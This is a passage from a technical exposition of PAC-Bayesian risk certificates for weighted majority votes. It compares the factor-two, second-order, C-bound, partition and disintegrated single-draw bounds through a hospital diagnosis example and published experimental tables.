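With $N=1$ this is the factor-two bound again. As $N$ grows, the average gets closer to the vote's own risk, but the factor of two in front remains.

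### Two worked cases

Suppose first that the hospital gave all 100 voters equal weight, that the average voter errs on 30% of patients, and that the joint error is 10%. The factor-two bound is 60% and the second-order bound is 40%. The variance is $0.10-0.30^2=0.01$, so the C-bound is $0.01/(0.01+0.04)=20\%$.

The true risk of this vote could be anything from zero to 20%. If half the voters err on each patient in a group that makes up 20% of the total, and a quarter err on each of the other patients, both averages match the given values. The vote then errs on 20% of patients if every tie goes the wrong way. If 20% of the voters err on each patient in one half of the total and 40% err on each patient in the other half, the averages are the same but the vote never errs. Lacasse and colleagues point out that no bound that uses only the mean and the variance can be tighter than the C-bound.

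Now take the hospital's three voters with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose that each has a true risk of 10% and that each pair errs together on 2% of patients. Independent errors would coincide on only 1%, so these errors are positively correlated. The squares of the weights add up to 0.345, which gives

$$\mathbb E[W^2]=0.345\times 10\%+0.655\times 2\%=4.76\%.$$

The factor-two bound is 20% and the other two bounds are both about 19%, but the vote errs on at most 6% of patients. The vote is wrong only when at least two of the three voters are wrong, and each of the three pairs errs together on 2% of patients. If those are the same patients for every pair, the vote errs on only 2%.

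In this case, drawing the same voter twice accounts for 3.45 of the 4.76 points of joint error. A patient whom only A misclassifies adds to $W^2$ even though the vote classifies that patient correctly. Spreading the weight over more voters reduces this effect. For 100 equally weighted voters with independent errors and a risk of 30% each, the second-order bound is 37% and the C-bound is 5%. If the hospital kept adding such voters, the C-bound would approach zero, while the second-order bound would approach four times the square of the individual risk, or 36%.

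### When the C-bound wins

The C-bound is never above the second-order bound, because $\mu=0$ is one of the choices it optimises over. Comparing it with the factor-two bound takes a little algebra. Write $r$ for $\mathbb E[W]$ and $e$ for $\mathbb E[W^2]$. For $r$ below 1/2,

$$\frac{e-r^2}{e-r+1/4}\le 2r\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e(1-2r)\le\frac r2(1-2r)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e\le\frac r2.$$

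The C-bound and the second-order bound are therefore both tighter than the factor-two bound when the joint error is less than half the average risk. When it is exactly half, all three bounds are equal.

With only two labels, this condition has a simpler form. Two voters disagree exactly when one errs and the other doesn't, so their expected disagreement is $d=2(r-e)$. The C-bound is the tightest of the three when the disagreement is at least as large as the average risk, and otherwise the factor-two bound is, as Bastian and colleagues also state. In the case with 100 voters, the disagreement is 40% and the average risk is 30%, so the C-bound is the tightest by a wide margin. For A, B and C, the disagreement is 10.5% and the average risk is 10%, so the three bounds nearly coincide. If all voters were identical, they would never disagree, and the second-order bound would be twice the factor-two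 bound.

Lacasse and colleagues tested how well these quantities track the risk of real votes. They ran AdaBoost, which builds a vote by adding simple rules one at a time, on 11 data sets and kept half of each for testing. The vote's test error had an almost linear relation to the C-bound computed on the test half, but no clear relation to the risk of the randomised classifier or to the variance of $W$ alone.

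### From population averages to certificates

These inequalities concern averages over the whole population of patients, so the hospital has to bound each average from its sample to get a certificate. The factor-two bound needs only the limit the hospital already has, so it certifies the vote at $2\times 11.52\%$, or 23.0%.

The second-order bound needs a limit on the joint error. Masegosa and colleagues get one by treating each pair of voters as a single classifier that errs when both do. The prior and posterior over pairs are products of the original ones, so the KL divergence doubles. With $\hat e$ for the joint error on the sample,

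$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\,\|\,e)\le\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives a version of the resulting certificate that is easier to minimise, but notes that the kl form is tighter.

Suppose each pair of the hospital's voters errs together on 200 of the 10,000 patients. With individual error rates of 9.5%, 10% and 10.8%, the joint error on the sample is 4.73%. The numerator is $7.05+8.29=15.34$, so the limit on the joint error is 6.0%, and four times that is 24.0%. The second-order bound was slightly better than the factor-two bound in the population, but the doubled divergence makes its certificate worse.

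The C-bound needs limits on two averages, each with half of $\delta$. The most direct method of Lacasse and colleagues uses the highest plausible joint error and the lowest plausible average risk to bound the variance, and then the highest plausible average risk to bound $(1/2-\mathbb E[W])^2$. No population can have its average risk at both ends of the range at once, so this method gives away some tightness. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping $\mu$ in the formula:

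$$R(\mathrm{MV})\le\frac{\mathbb E[W^2]-2\mu\,\mathbb E[W]+\mu^2}{(1/2-\mu)^2}.$$

The average risk now appears only once. The hospital needs a lower limit on it if $\mu$ is positive and an upper limit if $\mu$ is negative. Neither average appears in the denominator. The guarantee holds for all values of $\mu$ at once, so the hospital can search for the best one.

The table compares the population bounds with the certificates that the hospital could compute at $\delta=0.05$ from 10,000 patients, if the sample averages match those above. The case with 100 voters has zero divergence because the prior also weights the voters equally.

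| Conversion | 100 voters: population | 100 voters: certificate | A, B and C: population | A, B and C: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-two | 60% | 63.8% | 20% | 23.0% |
| Second-order | 40% | 45.1% | 19% | 24.0% |
| C-bound, both ends of the range | 20% | 51.4% | 19% | 26.4% |
| C-bound, with $\mu$ | 20% | 41.7% | 19% | 24.1% |

Estimating the averages more than doubles the C-bound for the 100 voters. The denominator in the bound's original form is only 0.05, so small uncertainties in the averages change the ratio greatly. With two labels, the denominator equals $1/4-d/2$, which approaches zero as the disagreement approaches one half. Boosting produces votes with disagreement near one half. On a mushroom data set, Lacasse and colleagues found that their certificates got worse after eight rounds of AdaBoost, although the C-bound on the test data kept falling.

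Unlabelled data can help, because counting disagreements between voters doesn't require the correct diagnosis. If the hospital had so many unlabelled samples that it knew the disagreement of its 100 voters to be exactly 40%, it could write the C-bound as

$$1-\frac{(1/2-r)^2}{1/4-d/2}$$

and would need only an upper limit on $r$. The Seeger–Maurer bound gives 31.9%, and the certificate falls from 41.7% to 34.4%.

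The certificate can't fall much further by this route. Lacasse and colleagues observe that the formula works in reverse, so any certificate on the C-bound implies a limit on the average risk. A certificate below 34.4% would imply a better limit than the Seeger–Maurer bound gives from the same 10,000 patients, and they consider it unlikely that a much better limit exists. They suggest using higher powers of $W$ instead, although the $k$-th power multiplies the KL divergence by $k$.

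The second-order bound can also use unlabelled data, in the form $4r-2d$. However, Masegosa and colleagues expect this form to beat a direct estimate of the joint error only when the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones. The hospital would need more than 100 million unlabelled examples.

The binomial bound involves a similar trade-off because its penalty contains $N$ times the KL divergence. Suppose the hospital's three voters never all misclassify the same patient in the sample. The certificate is then 23.0% for $N=1$, 22.0% for $N=3$ and 20.9% for $N=11$, but about 29% for $N=101$. The hospital must fix $N$ in advance or divide $\delta$ among the values it tries.

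All of these certificates are weaker than the one for voter A alone. With all the weight on A, the randomised classifier is already fixed, so its limit of 11.1% needs no conversion. The vote is more accurate on the sample, erring on at most 6% of patients compared with 9.5% for A, but its certified limit is about twice as high.

### Experiments on forests and mixed ensembles

Masegosa and colleagues computed these bounds for random forests, which are votes of decision trees trained on random draws from the data. Each draw leaves out about a third of the training examples, which can be used to score that tree without a separate validation set. The $n$ in the bound then becomes the size of the smallest left-out set. The joint error of two trees can be scored only on examples left out of both draws, about a ninth of the data.

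With 100 equally weighted trees, the second-order certificate was the tightest on five of 16 data sets, and the factor-two certificate was the tightest on most of the others. The forest's test error on MNIST was 3.1%. In their appendix, Masegosa and colleagues report certificates of 39.6% for the factor-two method, 35.9% for the second-order method and 51.7% for the C-bound. The factor-two calculation used about 20,400 images for each tree, and the second-order calculation used about 7,300 for each pair of trees.

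They also trained each tree on a smaller random sample, so that pairs of trees had more left-out examples in common. On one small data set, SVMGuide1, this lowered the second-order certificate from 28.2% to 18.8%, while the test error stayed at about 3%. On MNIST it raised the certificate to 38.3%, because the individual trees became less accurate.

The choice of bound matters more when the issuer uses it to set the weights. Wu and colleagues minimised several bounds over the weights of a forest and measured the resulting votes on test data. Each pair in the table gives the test error, then the certificate. The last column uses the C-bound with $\mu$.

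| Data | Equal weights, test error | Factor-two minimised | Second-order minimised | C-bound minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.2% | 16.0% / 38.0% | 3.2% / 35.4% | 3.2% / 36.0% |
| Letter (letters) | 3.8% | 14.1% / 38.6% | 4.0% / 45.0% | 4.0% / 45.1% |
| Adult (census records) | 16.9% | 19.4% / 43.9% | 17.0% / 57.0% | 17.0% / 55.1% |

As with the hospital's voters, minimising the factor-two bound moves nearly all the weight to a few of the best trees. On Letter, this gives the lowest certificate of the three bounds but more than triples the test error. An issuer who picks weights by the lowest certificate would therefore install a much worse classifier. The other two bounds keep the weight spread out and barely change the test error.

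Minimising the C-bound was difficult with earlier methods. Germain and colleagues' MinCq algorithm minimises the C-bound's value on the sample by solving a simple quadratic problem. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) points out that the certificate for the resulting vote can be vacuous, and instead directly minimises a PAC-Bayesian version of the C-bound.

As a further refinement, Wu and colleagues estimated $\mathbb E[(W-\mu)^2]$ as a single average, using a new inequality, PAC-Bayes-Bennett, that gives tighter limits when the averaged quantity varies little. The issuer must choose the inequality's parameters from a list, and the certificate has to allow for every entry on it. On the forests, this method often produced slightly more accurate votes, but its certificates were consistently looser than the second-order ones. Its certificate for MNIST was 38.5%.

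They also combined seven classifiers of different types, such as nearest-neighbour rules, a decision tree and logistic regression. The factor-two bound gave the lowest certificate on all 17 data sets, but the weights that minimised it did only about as well on test data as the best single classifier. On MNIST, these weights gave a test error of 3.5% and a certificate of 8.1%, while minimising the second-order bound gave 3.0% and 13.9%. With the second-order weights, the joint error (2.6%) was more than half the average risk (4.3%), so the factor-two bound would have been lower even if both had been known exactly.

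## Converting by the weights themselves

The second-order bound and the C-bound depend on how often voters err together, and they lost most of their advantage when the hospital had to estimate this frequency from its sample. The voting weights need no estimate, because the hospital set them. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the vote errs only when at least two voters are wrong, and any two voters hold at least 0.60 of the weight. This fact alone lowers the hospital's certificate for the vote from 23.0% to 19.2%. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025), later revised and retitled *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, builds a general method on this fact.

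### An identity for any fixed classifier

Let $h$ be any fixed classifier, such as the weighted vote. Write $a$ for the randomised classifier's error rate on the patients that $h$ gets right, and $b$ for its error rate on the patients that $h$ gets wrong. The overall risk of the randomised classifier is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

$$R(\rho)=b\,R(h)+a\,\big(1-R(h)\big).$$

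Solving for $R(h)$ gives, whenever $a\neq b$,

$$R(h)=\frac{R(\rho)-a}{b-a}.$$

The hospital's three voters each have a true risk of 10%. Suppose again that each pair errs together on 2% of patients. If the three never all err on the same patient, the vote errs on 6% of patients. The erring weight on those patients is 0.60, 0.65 or 0.75 equally often, so its average, $b$, is 66.7%. On the other 94%, $a$ is 6.4%, and the identity gives 6%. If every pair instead errs on the same 2% of patients, $b$ is 100%, $a$ is 8.2%, and the identity gives 2%.

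The individual error rates are the same in both cases, so everything depends on $a$ and $b$, which the hospital doesn't know. But it only needs lower limits on them. Let $\overline R$ be an upper limit on the randomised risk, and let $\underline a$ and $\underline b$ be lower limits on $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\overline R\;\ge\;b\,R(h)+a\,\big(1-R(h)\big)\;\ge\;\underline b\,R(h)+\underline a\,\big(1-R(h)\big).$$

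The last step holds because neither $R(h)$ nor $1-R(h)$ can be negative. If $\underline b>\underline a$, rearranging gives what Leblanc and Germain call the triple bound:

$$R(h)\le\frac{\overline R-\underline a}{\underline b-\underline a}.$$

A loose lower limit weakens the certificate but does not invalidate it. For a weighted vote, $a$ is at least 0 and $b$ is at least 1/2, and these limits give the factor-two bound.

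### Estimating the two error rates from data

One way to get better limits is to estimate $a$ and $b$ from the sample. Leblanc and Germain prove a version of the Seeger–Maurer bound for each group. If $h$ errs on $n_1$ of the $n$ examples, and the randomised classifier has an error rate of $\hat b$ on those, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat b\,\|\,b)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n_1}.$$

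The same inequality holds for $a$, with the number of correctly classified examples in the denominator. To get a lower limit, the issuer has to find the smallest value of $b$ that satisfies the inequality. The revised paper gives the inversion that returns the largest value, which is correct only for upper limits.

Suppose the hospital had chosen its vote using older records, before opening the file of 10,000 patients. Suppose also that the vote errs on 600 of these patients, and that the three voters never all err on the same patient. The randomised classifier's error rate is 66.7% on those 600 patients and 6.4% on the other 9,400. With a third of $\delta$ for each limit, the hospital gets $\overline R=11.6\%$, $\underline a=5.2\%$ and $\underline b=56.5\%$, and the triple bound is 12.5%.

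This is far below 23.0%, but the hospital would have no reason to use it. It could treat a vote fixed in advance as a single voter and give it the whole prior. The KL divergence is then zero, and the Seeger–Maurer bound on 600 errors is 7.0%, with no conversion. Leblanc and Germain see a use for the estimated version in finding a lower limit on the risk of $h$, which the conversions based on joint errors can't provide. With the inequalities reversed, this limit follows from a lower limit on the randomised risk and upper limits on $a$ and $b$.

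The proof needs $h$ to be fixed beforehand because it treats the sample examples that $h$ gets wrong as independent draws from all the patients that $h$ gets wrong. This holds when $h$ is chosen without the sample. If the hospital picks the vote after scoring the voters, the sample helps to decide which patients the vote gets wrong. In the extreme case, a classifier that has memorised the sample makes no errors on it, so there are no errors from which to estimate $b$. The inequality holds for every posterior at once, but only for one $h$, and the vote changes with the posterior because it uses the same weights.

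A hospital with few candidate votes could list them all in advance. In the example, the 100 voters can form 161,700 votes of three equally weighted members. If the hospital had given each of these the same prior probability before opening the file, the KL divergence for the vote of A, B and C would be $\ln 161{,}700\approx 12.0$. With 600 errors the limit would be 7.6%. But the hospital recorded a prior over single voters only, so it can't claim this figure afterwards. The method also doesn't suit votes whose weights can vary freely over many voters, because the list of votes becomes far too long.

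Leblanc and Germain remove the restriction differently, using limits on $a$ and $b$ that follow from the weights and hold for every possible population. An unlucky sample can't make these limits false, so they need no share of $\delta$, and they hold for all votes at once. The hospital can therefore choose its weights after seeing the scores, and only the certificate's limit on the randomised risk can fail.

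### The partition bound

When the randomised classifier draws a single voter, its chance of erring on a patient is $W$, the share of the voting weight that is wrong. The error rate $b$ is therefore the average of $W$ over the patients for whom $W\ge 1/2$. Since $W$ is always the total weight of some group of voters, it can't take every value above one half. The smallest value available to it is

$$t=\min_G\Big\{\sum_{h\in G}\rho(h)\;:\;\sum_{h\in G}\rho(h)\ge\tfrac12\Big\},$$

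where $G$ runs over all groups of voters. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so $b\ge t$. The only certain lower limit on $a$ is zero, because the voters might all be right about every patient whom the vote gets right. Putting both into the triple bound gives the partition bound:

$$R(\mathrm{MV})\le\frac{R(\rho)}{t}.$$

The hospital's pairs of voters hold 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75 of the weight, so $t=0.60$ and the certificate is $11.52\%/0.60$, or 19.2%.

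Markov's inequality gives the same result directly. No group of the hospital's voters has a combined weight between 0.50 and 0.60, so the events $W\ge 0.50$ and $W\ge 0.60$ are the same, and their probability is at most $\mathbb E[W]/0.60$. With more than two labels, a vote can be right even when voters holding more than half of the weight are wrong, because the wrong voters may choose different labels. Counting those cases as errors keeps the limit valid.

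The hospital can lower this certificate without changing any diagnosis by giving A, B and C weights of 1/3 each, because any two of them still overrule the third. The randomised classifier's limit rises from 11.5% to 11.6%, but $t$ rises from 0.60 to 0.67, so the certificate falls to 17.4%. For three equally weighted voters, no bound based on their average risk alone can use a smaller factor than $1/t$. Suppose each voter errs on 10% of patients, and each of the three pairs errs together on a different 5%. The vote then errs on 15%, which is exactly $10\%/(2/3)$.

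The gap in the possible values of $W$ also tightens the second-order bound on the vote's risk from $4\,\mathbb E[W^2]$ to $\mathbb E[W^2]/t^2$. With the original weights, the hospital's limit of 6.0% on the joint error then gives a risk bound of 16.7% instead of 24.0%. Equal weights give 13.4%. An issuer who plans to compute a certificate from each average and report the lower one has to allot $\delta/2$ to each certificate.

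These gains disappear when many voters share the weight. Among 100 equal voters, any 50 hold exactly half of the weight, so $t=0.50$ and the partition bound is the factor-two bound. The C-bound with $\mu$ therefore still gives the lowest certificate for these voters. Unequal weights rarely help much. Thirty voters form more than a billion groups, and unless a few voters hold most of the weight, some group's total is almost certainly very close to one half.

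The bound is tightest when one voter dominates. With weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on A, B and C, the limit on the randomised risk is 11.1%, $t$ is 0.90 and the certificate is 12.4%. But A outweighs B and C together, so the vote always matches A's prediction, and the hospital can certify A alone at 11.1% without any conversion.

The name comes from the partition problem, which is to split a list of numbers into two groups with totals as equal as possible. The total of the heavier group is $t$. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every list, but the lists that arise here are mostly easy. Leblanc and Germain's solver took between 10 and 125 milliseconds on average for votes with up to 1,250 voters, and about 50 seconds for 100,000. They allowed it five seconds in their experiments and would have used $t=1/2$ if it had run out of time. An auditor should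 check for such a fallback, because a search that stops early may miss the most even split, and using the best split found would then overstate $t$ and make the certificate too low.

### Posteriors over whole votes

A posterior that draws one voter at a time is called categorical. The risk of its randomised classifier is an average of the voters' risks, so it can't be lower than the best voter's risk, as Leblanc and Germain note in a draft appendix. Dividing this risk by $t$ can only raise it. So as long as the bound on the randomised classifier holds, a partition certificate for such a posterior is at least the true risk of the best single voter, even if the vote is much more accurate.

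Leblanc and Germain avoid this floor by using posteriors over whole sets of weights. For each prediction, the randomised classifier draws a new set of weights and returns the result of the vote with those weights. The voters' errors can cancel within each vote, so the average risk of the draws can be lower than the risk of any single voter.

**Dirichlet weights.** The Dirichlet distribution produces non-negative weights that add up to one. It has one positive parameter per voter, and a voter's average weight is its parameter divided by the total $s$ of all the parameters. The larger $s$ is, the closer the drawn weights stay to their averages. The fixed classifier is the vote with the average weights. If a share $W$ of the average weight is wrong about a patient, a drawn vote errs with probability

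$$I_{1/2}\big(s(1-W),\,sW\big),$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard software can compute. Zantedeschi and colleagues had already used this closed form to train randomised votes. The probability rises with $W$, and $W$ is at least $t$ whenever the fixed vote errs, so replacing $W$ by $t$ gives a lower limit on $b$.

For $t=0.60$, this limit is 75% at $s=10$, 82% at $s=20$ and 98% at $s=100$. As $s$ approaches zero, each draw puts nearly all its weight on one voter, and the limit returns to the categorical value of 60%. The drawback of a large $s$ is that concentrating the posterior usually raises its KL divergence from a spread-out prior. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* also uses a posterior over weights, but the issuer draws one set of weights and certifies the resulting vote.

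**Gaussian weights.** The posterior adds independent normal noise with variance one to each chosen weight, which can be any real number. With $V$ voters and two labels, the margin is the absolute difference between the total weights for the two labels. A drawn vote errs with probability $\Phi(\text{margin}/\sqrt V)$ when the fixed vote is right about a patient and $1-\Phi(\text{margin}/\sqrt V)$ when it is wrong, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$.

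The margin can't be smaller than the difference between the two groups in the most even split, which gives a lower limit on $b$. It also can't be larger than the sum of the absolute weights, which gives a lower limit on $a$ above zero. For example, if 100 voters have absolute weights that add up to 10, then $a$ is at least $\Phi(1)$, or 15.9%. With a randomised limit of 30% and $b$ known only to be at least 50%, the certificate is

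$$\frac{30\%-15.9\%}{50\%-15.9\%}\approx 41\%,$$

compared with 60% from the factor-two bound.

For more than two labels, Leblanc and Germain derive a formula for the risk of the Gaussian randomised classifier, but they found no matching limits on $a$ and $b$. With this formula, the factor-two, second-order and binomial bounds can use Gaussian weights on such problems, but the partition bound can't.

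### Adjusting the weights after training

An issuer can't minimise the partition bound with the usual gradient methods, because finding the most even split is not a smooth operation. Leblanc and Germain therefore first minimise the bound on the randomised risk, then adjust the weights to make them harder to split evenly.

- They set the smallest weights to zero, because small weights help to balance the two groups.
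- They raise weights in the heavier group and lower weights in the lighter one, changing one weight at a time.
- They multiply all the weights by a common factor when this lowers the bound. For Dirichlet and Gaussian posteriors, the vote stays the same but the draws become more or less concentrated around it.

They repeat each adjustment until it brings no further improvement. The issuer then has to recompute the empirical risk and the KL divergence for the final weights. When Leblanc and Germain tested the adjustments separately, some data sets benefited, but many of the gains were marginal or absent. The adjustments barely changed the test error. They were quick to run, except that changing one weight at a time took more than a minute on the Adult data.

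### Certificates and accuracy on twelve data sets

Leblanc and Germain compared the methods on 12 data sets, with five random seeds each. For the seven data sets with two labels, they used decision stumps as voters, which are rules that compare one measurement with one threshold. For the other five, which have more labels, they trained forests of 200 trees and used cross-bounding.

They also included a bound from an older theory, which increases with the flexibility of the whole class of votes, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. For weighted votes this dimension equals the number of voters, including those with hardly any weight. The hospital's bound would count all 100 of its voters, and its certificate would be 31% even with only 600 errors.

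Each pair in the table gives the certificate, then the test error.

| Data | Factor-two | Second-order | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 46.9% / 22.2% | 52.9% / 15.8% | 23.2% / 21.7% |
| SVMGuide1 | 17.4% / 7.0% | 28.2% / 7.0% | 8.7% / 7.0% |
| Mushroom | 12.2% / 4.8% | 20.6% / 0.5% | 6.1% / 4.8% |
| MNIST (digits) | 26.9% / 8.0% | 44.7% / 4.4% | 23.6% / 22.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 40.7% / 17.1% | 58.6% / 13.0% | 26.6% / 25.4% |
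| Pendigits (pen-written digits) | 12.0% / 2.5% | 17.1% / 1.5% | 8.9% / 1.4% |
| Sensorless (motor signals) | 16.8% / 4.1% | 21.2% / 3.9% | 1.4% / 0.4% |

For each method, Leblanc and Germain tried every type of posterior it allows and reported the one with the lowest certificate. An issuer who does the same has to divide $\delta$ among the types. With three types, this adds only about 1.1 to the numerator of the bound.

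They report that the partition certificate was at least as good as every alternative on all 12 data sets, and often about half the next best. Part of this advantage comes only from avoiding an unnecessary doubling. On SVMGuide1 and Mushroom, the partition certificate is exactly half the factor-two certificate, and the test errors are identical. A factor of exactly two means that $t=1$, which is only possible if one stump holds all the weight, and such a classifier needs no conversion, as with the hospital's voter A.

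On MNIST, the vote chosen with the partition method has a certificate of 23.6% and errs on 22.6% of test images. The vote chosen with the factor-two bound has a certificate of 26.9% but errs on only 8.0%. An issuer who compared only certificates would therefore choose the first vote, whose certificate is 3.3 percentage points lower but which makes nearly three times as many errors. The categorical posterior gave the lowest certificate here. A certificate so close to the test error suggests that almost all the weight is on one tree, although Leblanc and Germain don't report the weights.

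The loss of accuracy on Adult is smaller but still matters. The partition vote errs on 21.7% of test records, compared with 15.8% for the vote chosen with the second-order bound. Always predicting the more common class would do almost as well as the partition vote, because only about 24% of the people in this data set belong to the other class.

The results on Pendigits and Sensorless show that a certificate can improve without a loss of accuracy. On Sensorless, the partition method has the lowest certificate and the lowest test error by a wide margin. On both data sets the chosen posterior was Dirichlet, which is consistent with the advantage of certifying whole votes instead of single voters. The size of the gain on Sensorless is worth checking independently, because the first version of the paper reported a certificate of 11.4% and a test error of 10.6% for the partition method on this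 data set, while the figures for the other methods were the same as in the revision.

Leblanc and Germain describe a trade-off between accurate votes with inadequate certificates and less accurate votes whose certificates represent them well. But a certificate can be close to a classifier's true error rate because that error rate is high. An issuer can avoid much of the trade-off by first choosing the weights for accuracy and then computing the certificate. For any categorical posterior, the partition bound is never worse than the factor-two bound, and both are computed from the same limit on the randomised risk, so the issuer can report the lower one without dividing $\delta$.

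## Certifying one vote drawn at random

When the posterior is a distribution over whole sets of weights, the partition bound certifies the vote with the average weights. The hospital can also draw one set of weights at random from the posterior and install the vote with those weights. A disintegrated bound certifies this vote without a factor of two or an estimate of how often voters err together, but it holds only if the hospital draws once and keeps the result.

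### A vote with random weights

The method builds on the stochastic majority vote of Zantedeschi and colleagues, a randomised classifier that draws a new set of weights for each prediction. Each set of weights $\theta$ defines a vote $\mathrm{MV}_\theta$, and $P$ and $Q$ are a prior and a posterior over such sets. The Seeger–Maurer bound applies to whole votes instead of single voters, with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ as the divergence.

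Suppose the hospital had also recorded a Dirichlet prior, with a parameter of 0.01 for each of its 100 voters, before opening the file of 10,000 patients. This prior favours votes in which a few voters hold nearly all the weight. After scoring the voters, the hospital raises the parameters of A, B and C to 10 and leaves the other 97 at 0.01.

With two labels, the closed form for Dirichlet weights gives the exact empirical risk of this classifier. About 3% of the drawn votes err on a patient when only A is wrong, and about 97% err when A and B are both wrong. Suppose again that each pair of voters errs together on 200 patients and that all three never err on the same patient. Then exactly one voter errs on 1,830 patients and exactly two err on 600, so the empirical risk is about 6.4%.

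The KL divergence is 15.0, so the limit is 8.2%, compared with 11.1% for voter A alone. The empirical risk is computed exactly, so the certificate needs no extra term for the error of estimating it from random draws. With more than two labels, the limit stays valid but may be looser.

The choice of prior matters more here than it did for single voters, because the KL divergence is no longer capped at 4.6. Zantedeschi and colleagues note that the divergence grows with the number of voters, even if many are near copies of one another. If the hospital had recorded a prior with every parameter equal to 1, which treats all sets of weights as equally likely, the other 97 voters would hold most of the weight at first. For any two of A, B and C to reliably outvote everyone else, the hospital would have to raise their parameters to about 200 each. The divergence would then be about 184, and the limit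 for a vote that errs on 6% of the sample would be nearly 12%.

Zantedeschi and colleagues found that the best prior varies with the data. On Protein, a data set of protein structures, a prior that favours a few voters generally gave better results, while on MNIST a prior close to equal weights did. An issuer who wants to tune the prior has to use separate data.

On real data, their votes were about as accurate as those trained with older bounds. They were clearly more accurate only on an artificial problem with two interlocking half-circles, which a good vote can separate without error. In another experiment, this advantage disappeared as the inputs became noisier, perhaps because the 0-1 loss is the same for a narrow majority as for a wide one.

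### Drawing once

Catoni, and Blanchard and Fleuret, published bounds for a single draw in 2007. Rivasplata and co-workers proved a more general version in 2020, and Bastian and colleagues apply it to voting weights. Let $Q_S$ be the posterior that a training procedure produces from the sample $S$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and one draw of $\theta$ from $Q_S$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(\mathrm{MV}_\theta)\,\big\|\,R(\mathrm{MV}_\theta)\big)\le\frac1n\left(\ln\frac{Q_S(\theta)}{P(\theta)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right).$$

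Both risks are now for one fixed vote. The logarithm of a density ratio replaces the KL divergence. It measures how much more likely the posterior was than the prior to produce the drawn weights, and its average over draws from $Q_S$ is the KL divergence.

The proof is shorter than the one for the randomised classifier. Consider the quantity

$$Z(S,\theta)=\frac{P(\theta)}{Q_S(\theta)}\,e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(\mathrm{MV}_\theta)\|R(\mathrm{MV}_\theta))}.$$

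Averaging $Z$ over draws from $Q_S$ cancels the posterior and leaves an average under the prior. That average is the quantity $X(S)$ from the earlier proof, with votes in place of voters, and its mean over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. By Markov's inequality, $Z$ exceeds $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$ over the sample and the draw together. Taking logarithms and dividing by $n$ gives the bound.

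Suppose the hospital draws weights of 0.39 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.25 for C, with 0.02 shared among the other 97 voters. Any two of the three main voters outvote everyone else, so this vote errs on the same 600 patients as before. The logarithm of the density ratio is 15.9, and the limit on the vote's risk is 7.8%, compared with 17.4% from the partition bound for a vote that makes the same predictions. The hospital may change the drawn weights only if every prediction stays the same. For example, it could delete the 97 small weights, because no combination of them can change a prediction.

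The confidence parameter now allows for an unlucky draw as well as an unlucky sample. The theorem does not separately limit the probability of an unlucky draw, so an unlucky sample might make the bound false for most of the votes the hospital could have drawn.

The bound also covers only the posterior from which the hospital draws, whereas the classical bound covers all posteriors at once. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires an algorithm, fixed in advance, that turns the sample into a posterior. The hospital may compare many posteriors before it draws, as long as the comparison is part of that algorithm, but it may not draw a vote from each posterior and keep the vote with the lowest certificate.

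### Replacing the density ratio with a divergence

When an issuer trains the posterior by minimising this bound, the density ratio in the objective changes with every draw. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) lists as an advantage that the ratio depends only on the drawn classifier and the sample, but notes that its variance can be high. For the hospital's posterior, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of only 1.4. For Gaussian distributions over the weights of a neural network, with the same fixed variance in the prior and the posterior, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 60 at a divergence of 1,800. The penalty in the objective would then change from one training step to the next even if the posterior had not changed.

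Viallard and colleagues use the Rényi divergence instead, which compares the two distributions as a whole. For an order $\lambda>1$ it is

$$D_\lambda(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right)^{\lambda}\right].$$

It approaches the KL divergence as $\lambda$ approaches 1 and never decreases as $\lambda$ grows. Applied to votes, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw,

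$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(\mathrm{MV}_\theta)\,\big\|\,R(\mathrm{MV}_\theta)\big)\le\frac1n\left(D_\lambda(Q_S\|P)+\frac{2\lambda-1}{\lambda-1}\ln\frac2\delta+\ln(2\sqrt n)\right).$$

The proof applies Markov's inequality twice, once for the draw and once for the sample, with half of $\delta$ for each. Between these steps, Hölder's inequality replaces the posterior with the prior and introduces the divergence. The penalty no longer depends on the drawn weights, so it changes smoothly as training adjusts the posterior, but the confidence term is larger. At $\lambda=1.5$, the value Bastian and colleagues use, $\ln(2/\delta)$ is multiplied by 4.

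The table splits up the numerator for the hospital. Each total also includes $\ln(2\sqrt n)\approx 5.3$.

| Certificate | Distance from prior | Confidence term | Total | Empirical risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights for each prediction | 15.0 | 3.0 | 23.3 | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| One draw, density ratio | 15.9 | 3.0 | 24.2 | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| One draw, Rényi | 15.4 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 6.0% | 8.2% |

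The Rényi divergence is at least as large as the average log ratio, although the log ratio for this draw happens to be larger. Nearly all of the difference between the two single-draw certificates comes from the confidence term, which matters less as the sample grows.

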